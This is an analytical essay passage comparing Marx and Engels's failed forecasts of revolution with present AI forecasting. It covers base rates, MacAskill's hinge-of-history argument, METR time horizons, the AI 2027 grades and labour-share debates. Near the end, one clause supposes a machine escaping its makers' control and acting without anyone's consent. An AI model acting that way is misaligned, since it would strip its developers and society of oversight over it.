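Merton's suggestion does not fit the timing of British wage growth. Wages there began their long rise in the 1840s, when hardly anyone had read the *Manifesto*, and *Capital* had no English translation until 1887. They also rose in trades without unions, at a time when most workers did not belong to one. The suggestion does not fit the United States either, where wages rose for a century without a large socialist party. Unions may well have made wages rise faster, but Marx did not found the British ones.

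German social insurance is a much better example. Bismarck said openly that he wanted sickness insurance and pensions to draw workers away from the Social Democrats. A socialist movement that grew partly on the promise of capitalism's collapse helped reduce the insecurity that Engels expected to drive workers towards it. The forecast was still false. Merton's idea explains the error, but in a way that counts against the theory, because Marx left out how governments would react to the movement he was building.

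Anyone who uses this idea to explain the failures should apply it to the successes too. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), a study of Polish Marxism, discusses the reverse case, in which something happens because people act as though it were bound to happen. The Bolsheviks had read Marx and believed that history was on their side. Russia had a workers' revolution in 1917 partly because such a party existed, so the forecast helped bring about the event that counts as its best result. The success still has some value, but it is poor evidence that economic development alone was leading to revolution.

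### Tendencies and possibilities

Many of Marx's readers would say that his predictions should not be scored as simply right or wrong. Mises Wire, a publication critical of Marxism, fairly summarizes their argument that Marx described tendencies that might not prevail and made no unconditional predictions. On this view, workers in 1918 had a chance to end capitalism and did not take it.

This defence is the best available. It fits volume 3 of *Capital* and the letters on Russia well, but it fits the "iron necessity" of the 1867 preface and the "necessity of nature" in the Erfurt Programme badly. Some Marxists would not want it. George Novack, for example, answered Popper in *Understanding History* by insisting that the purpose of science is to "foresee correctly".

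Defenders who read the predictions as claims about tendencies have to give up much of what was predicted, because "Wages tend to fall, but other forces may raise them" is compatible with any movement of wages. Such a claim is definite only if its author also states how strong the forces are or what would show that a force was absent. Basu and Manolakos tried to do this for the American rate of profit. Few defenders have done the same for the predictions of misery or revolution.

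A claim about possibility is also weaker than the parties needed. Eight of the general crises since the *Manifesto*, those of 1857, 1866, 1873, 1900, 1907, 1929, the mid-1970s and 2008, passed without putting workers in power permanently in a leading industrial country.

| Chance of lasting workers' power in each crisis | Chance of none in eight crises |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 20% | 17% |
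| 10% | 43% |

Defenders can therefore be right that revolution was possible in every crisis, if they mean a chance of about one in ten. If it had been likely each time, capitalism would have needed extraordinary luck to survive them all. These figures are only a rough guide to how high the chance could have been, because crises differ, and 1929 threatened more governments than 1866 did.

The defence that Marx described only tendencies also has to apply to every forecast in the table. If the growth of misery was only a tendency, so was the growth of large firms, and Marx can't be excused for the first and credited with the second. Writers who call the 1887 forecast a prophecy and the 1850 one only a possibility are choosing the description after seeing how each turned out.

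## What the record implies for forecasts about AI

Some AI researchers expect AI to transform society within a few decades, and others within a few years. Marx's failure can't show that they are wrong, because they hold a different theory, but it can contribute to a base rate, a starting estimate of how often claims of a certain kind come true.

### From a failed record to a base rate

To get a base rate, a forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and counts how often the predicted event happened. He then adjusts the figure for evidence about the new case. If seven of a country's last ten bridges ran over budget, the starting estimate of the chance that the next one will is about 70 per cent. The estimate should be lower if the builder has just finished an identical bridge on budget.

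If none of the past cases came true, simple division gives a chance of zero, which is far too confident after a handful of cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this. If s of n past cases came true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before counting any cases, the forecaster thinks every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With no cases, it gives a probability of one half.

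Marx and Engels's forecasts included five that workers would come to power: in Germany in 1848, in France in 1850, in England after a crisis in 1852 or 1853, on the Continent after the crisis of 1857, and through the German Social Democrats by about 1901. All five failed. If they are treated as independent, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next forecast of this kind a (0 + 1)/(5 + 2) chance of success, or about 14 per cent. But the same two men made them all, and each forecast assumed that industrial workers would act together to take over the state. If that assumption was wrong, all five were bound to fail, and the fifth failure added little evidence to the first. Counted as a single case, they give a chance of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one third.

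The record of one tradition therefore settles very little. Under Laplace's rule, it lowers the estimated chance that a forecast of a new social order will come true from a half to a third, and that result depends more on the rule's starting assumption of even odds than on Marx. Few people would give such a forecast an even chance before looking at any history. Someone who starts at 2 per cent may be right, but can't cite Marx as the main reason.

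The estimate depends even more on what the forecaster counts. If only forecasts that came true in full count as successes, Laplace's rule gives the next forecast a 5 per cent chance of success based on the consequences in the score table (0 of 19) and a 54 per cent chance based on the trends (14 of 26). The cases within each set are not independent either.

A critic can also choose a wider class of predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that were supposed to destroy industrial civilisation, and adds the fear of AI as the latest. But predictions of human extinction can only have failed so far, because nobody would be left to record a success. Some items on the list were also warnings that governments acted on, by controlling weapons and cleaning up the air. Marx's forecasts are better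 evidence in the first respect, because people would have been left to record a workers' revolution.

AI research has its own record of failed forecasts. In 1965 the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether such cases should make people discount newer forecasts. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes another approach, which is to forecast transformative AI using only how long people have tried to build it and how much they have invested.

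Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years without success. On Laplace's assumptions, counting each year as one trial, they have a 10/81, or 12 per cent, chance of succeeding in the next ten. But spending has grown enormously. If effort is the right thing to count, and the next ten years bring as much of it as the previous seventy, the same history gives a chance of 70/141, or about half.

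### MacAskill's argument about special times

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more general reason for doubt, which does not depend on any particular failure. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) takes its title phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most decisive in human history. MacAskill called a time influential if people living then can do a great deal of good, in expectation, by spending resources directly instead of investing them. He asked how likely it is that, of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live, those alive now are among the most influential.

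MacAskill argued that, before looking at the evidence, people should think of themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live. If that is a hundred trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if a person is among that million than if they are not. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. It is about 3 for a clinical trial that just passes the usual test of significance, and 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill thought the case for a decisive century rested on informal arguments, and generally not on data or extrapolated trends.

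He also found the claim suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, a person who concludes that he lives at the decisive moment should first suspect his own reasoning.

MacAskill had put a number on this suspicion in an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose one century in a hundred looks decisive to the people living in it when it isn't. Strong-seeming evidence then has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the chance that ours is the most influential century from one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000. If the share is five in a hundred, the factor drops to 20 and the chance to one in 5,000. MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Among the times that could have looked decisive, he listed the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the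 start of the industrial revolution. Marx and Engels wrote within living memory of the last of these and certainly thought their own time was decisive.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied under the post that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting estimate and that MacAskill had chosen it badly. An event that fixes the whole future can happen only once, so it is likelier to come early than late. Ord applied Laplace's rule to the roughly 2,000 centuries of human existence without such an event, and got a chance of about one in 2,000 for this century. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting by lives instead of centuries gave a chance of about one in 20. He thought the available evidence could easily push it above 10 per cent.

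MacAskill answered that Ord's figure depended on when the count started. Starting with the industrial revolution, for example, gives about one in five. The rule also gives wrong answers when the total population is known. If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three-quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord replied that he would not use the rule in such cases. He conceded that his formula was mainly an illustration, and insisted only that the chance should decline over time.

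Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different fault. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people now alive or still to come is at least a tenth of 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. The small chance of a short future accounts for most of the average probability across possible futures, because MacAskill's figure for a population that settles the galaxy was only one in a million trillion.

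These replies weaken the case for the argument's enormous numbers, but not its warning about false alarms. Marx and Engels are a good example, since they raised a false alarm despite having a detailed theory and a good deal of data. But the argument is only about whether this is the most influential time in history. AI could automate most work by 2050 without that being true, just as steam power remade society without settling its whole future. Someone can accept everything MacAskill wrote in 2020 and still expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

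MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He also said that reasoning from how things work had done better than expecting long-run patterns to continue, citing the first months of Covid-19, solar power and AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI packed a century of progress into a decade.

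His best reason is that the evidence has improved. In 2020 he complained that the case did not rest on extrapolated trends, and there are now several trends to extrapolate. His comparison of the two ways of reasoning is weaker, because he said he had kept score only informally and wished he had done it properly, and people who keep score from memory tend to remember the successes. He also acknowledged that "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions, did not share his views.

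### Mechanisms and measured curves

Marx mostly reasoned from a mechanism to an end state, and some AI forecasters do the same. In the best-known version, a machine becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved machine improves itself faster, and whoever controls the result, or the machine itself, determines the future. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history moves. They separate forecasters who think the transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only probable. Marx's readers divide similarly over whether he was describing an "iron necessity" or only tendencies.

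Other AI forecasts extend a measured curve, which is also an old practice. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to conclude in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams thought coal output had doubled about every ten years in the nineteenth century. At that rate, it would have grown about four-thousandfold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

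The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that any single technology levels off but a new one takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. Computing followed this pattern for most of the twentieth century, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and microchips replaced single transistors. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, but the history of computing is not evidence for these extensions.

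The closest match to AI forecasts in the Marxist record is Engels's extrapolation of the socialist vote in Germany. The nearest modern counterpart to that vote is probably the time horizon measured by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 170 times as long, or a little over seven doublings.

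| Doubling time | Source | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), trend since 2024 | Late 2027 |
| About 4 months | Anthropic (June 2026) | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | METR (January 2026), trend since 2019 | Early 2030 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by more than two years, much as it did with Engels's elections. Unlike the number of votes, the length of a task has no obvious ceiling, but the money behind the trend does. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He used this to argue that the next five to ten years are special, and it also implies slower progress afterwards if AI has not begun to speed up its own development by then. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

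Popper would have objected that nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. This is a strong objection to claims to know how AI will work in 2040, but a weaker one to forecasts that extrapolate trends, because engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades without knowing in advance how they would do it.

Even if the curve holds, AI may not transform society. A model that can finish a year-long software project half the time may still fail at work that nobody has specified clearly. Firms would have to reorganise around it, and governments could restrict it or share out the gains, as Bismarck did with social insurance.

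Marx usually went wrong in predicting revolution, which required millions of people to risk their jobs or lives for a common purpose. An employer needs only a financial reason to replace clerks with software, and a machine that escaped its makers' control would not need anybody's consent. The Marxist record is therefore a fair guide to predictions that automation will cause a revolt or end private ownership, but a much weaker guide to whether automation will happen.

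AI forecasts may also help bring about what they predict, as Marx's did in Russia. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines because of the advantage of being first. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates the same pressure. Companies that expect a race spend more, and their spending speeds up the progress they predicted. A forecast that came true this way would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the transformation had been inevitable.

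### How recent AI forecasts are turning out

Several AI forecasters publish their misses, which neither Engels nor Bebel did systematically. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them about the following twelve months, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a respectable record for short-range forecasts, but predicting companies and products a year ahead is a poor test of the ability to foresee a new kind of society.

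The best-known longer forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, depending on the method, and the mean across individual predictions is 75 per cent. At the 65 per cent pace, the advance to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group expects slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further.

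The forecast was therefore too fast, like those of Marx and Engels, but only modestly so far, and only its early and easily measured predictions have reached their dates. The vote Engels forecast also grew at roughly 55 to 65 per cent of the rate he had assumed, which was too slow to produce the result he expected. A shortfall of this size weakens a forecast only slightly if the trend continues, but seriously if growth is starting to level off.

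FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had thought the scenario too fast, reports that three of the scenario's authors moved their dates later during 2025 and that two of them moved their dates earlier again in early 2026. Readers can't tell from these changes alone whether the forecasters are learning from evidence or following the mood of their field. The published grades help because they let outsiders see which measurements changed.

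Other forecasters have expected slower progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals, assuming such AI arrives this century. These experts' caution isn't enough to justify expecting a slow transition, because it has already led to errors on questions that have come due.

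In 2020, forecasters on the website Metaculus typically expected the first general AI system to be decades away. In July 2026 their median date was October 2032. Most of the change came in 2022 and early 2023, and the date has stayed in the early 2030s for most of the time since. This move to earlier dates differs from the Marxist pattern, in which a later deadline replaced each missed one. The forecasts are still opinions, though, and hope or alarm can shorten a crowd's estimate as well as an individual's.

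Some AI forecasts have been too early and others too late, so there is no reason to move every AI date later just because Marx and Engels were always too early.

### Comparisons with Marx, and the labour share

*Karl Marx's Eerie AI Prediction* (Mind Matters, 2018) discusses a direct comparison between Marx and AI forecasters, made by the American technology writer George Gilder in *Life after Google*. Gilder argues that Marx mistook the industry of his own day for the final stage of production, and that Silicon Valley is making the same mistake about AI. The article cites the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in Marx's notebooks of 1858, where he reasoned that as production comes to depend more on science and machinery than on hours worked, labour time can no longer measure wealth and production for exchange breaks down. Output per hour in the United States has risen more than tenfold since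 then without any such breakdown. But workers are still needed almost everywhere, so the extreme case Marx imagined remains untested.

Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council, compares predictions of an AI apocalypse with religious ones. It describes a pattern in which a crisis leads to a perfected world, either a heavenly kingdom or, in secular versions, a society without scarcity. Marx's prediction of revolution followed by abundance fits this pattern well. The resemblance is a reason to check whether a forecaster has skipped steps in reaching the predicted ending, but it isn't evidence about AI, because a sound warning of a real disaster would follow the same pattern.

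A forecaster can reject the comparison by showing that the condition behind the earlier failure no longer holds, as in the recent debate on labour's share of income. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong that inequality tended to grow without limit in the past, because more machines made each worker more valuable. If AI and robots could do everything people can, this would no longer be true, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021) sets out conditions under which labour's share would fall towards zero, including that automation is possible in every sector, that machines can reproduce themselves cheaply enough, and that richer consumers do not shift their spending towards goods that need human workers. Albrecht's *Will AI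 Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) examines Trammell and Patel's claims that the share will reach zero and that a worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Trammell has since questioned the premise himself. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* he points out that people may go on paying for some things, such as concerts, partly because a human performs them. If labour's share did collapse, Marx's 1849 forecast that workers would fall behind owners would come true, perhaps even while wages rose. His forecast that they would then take power would be harder to fulfil, because workers whom nobody needs cannot stop production by going on strike.
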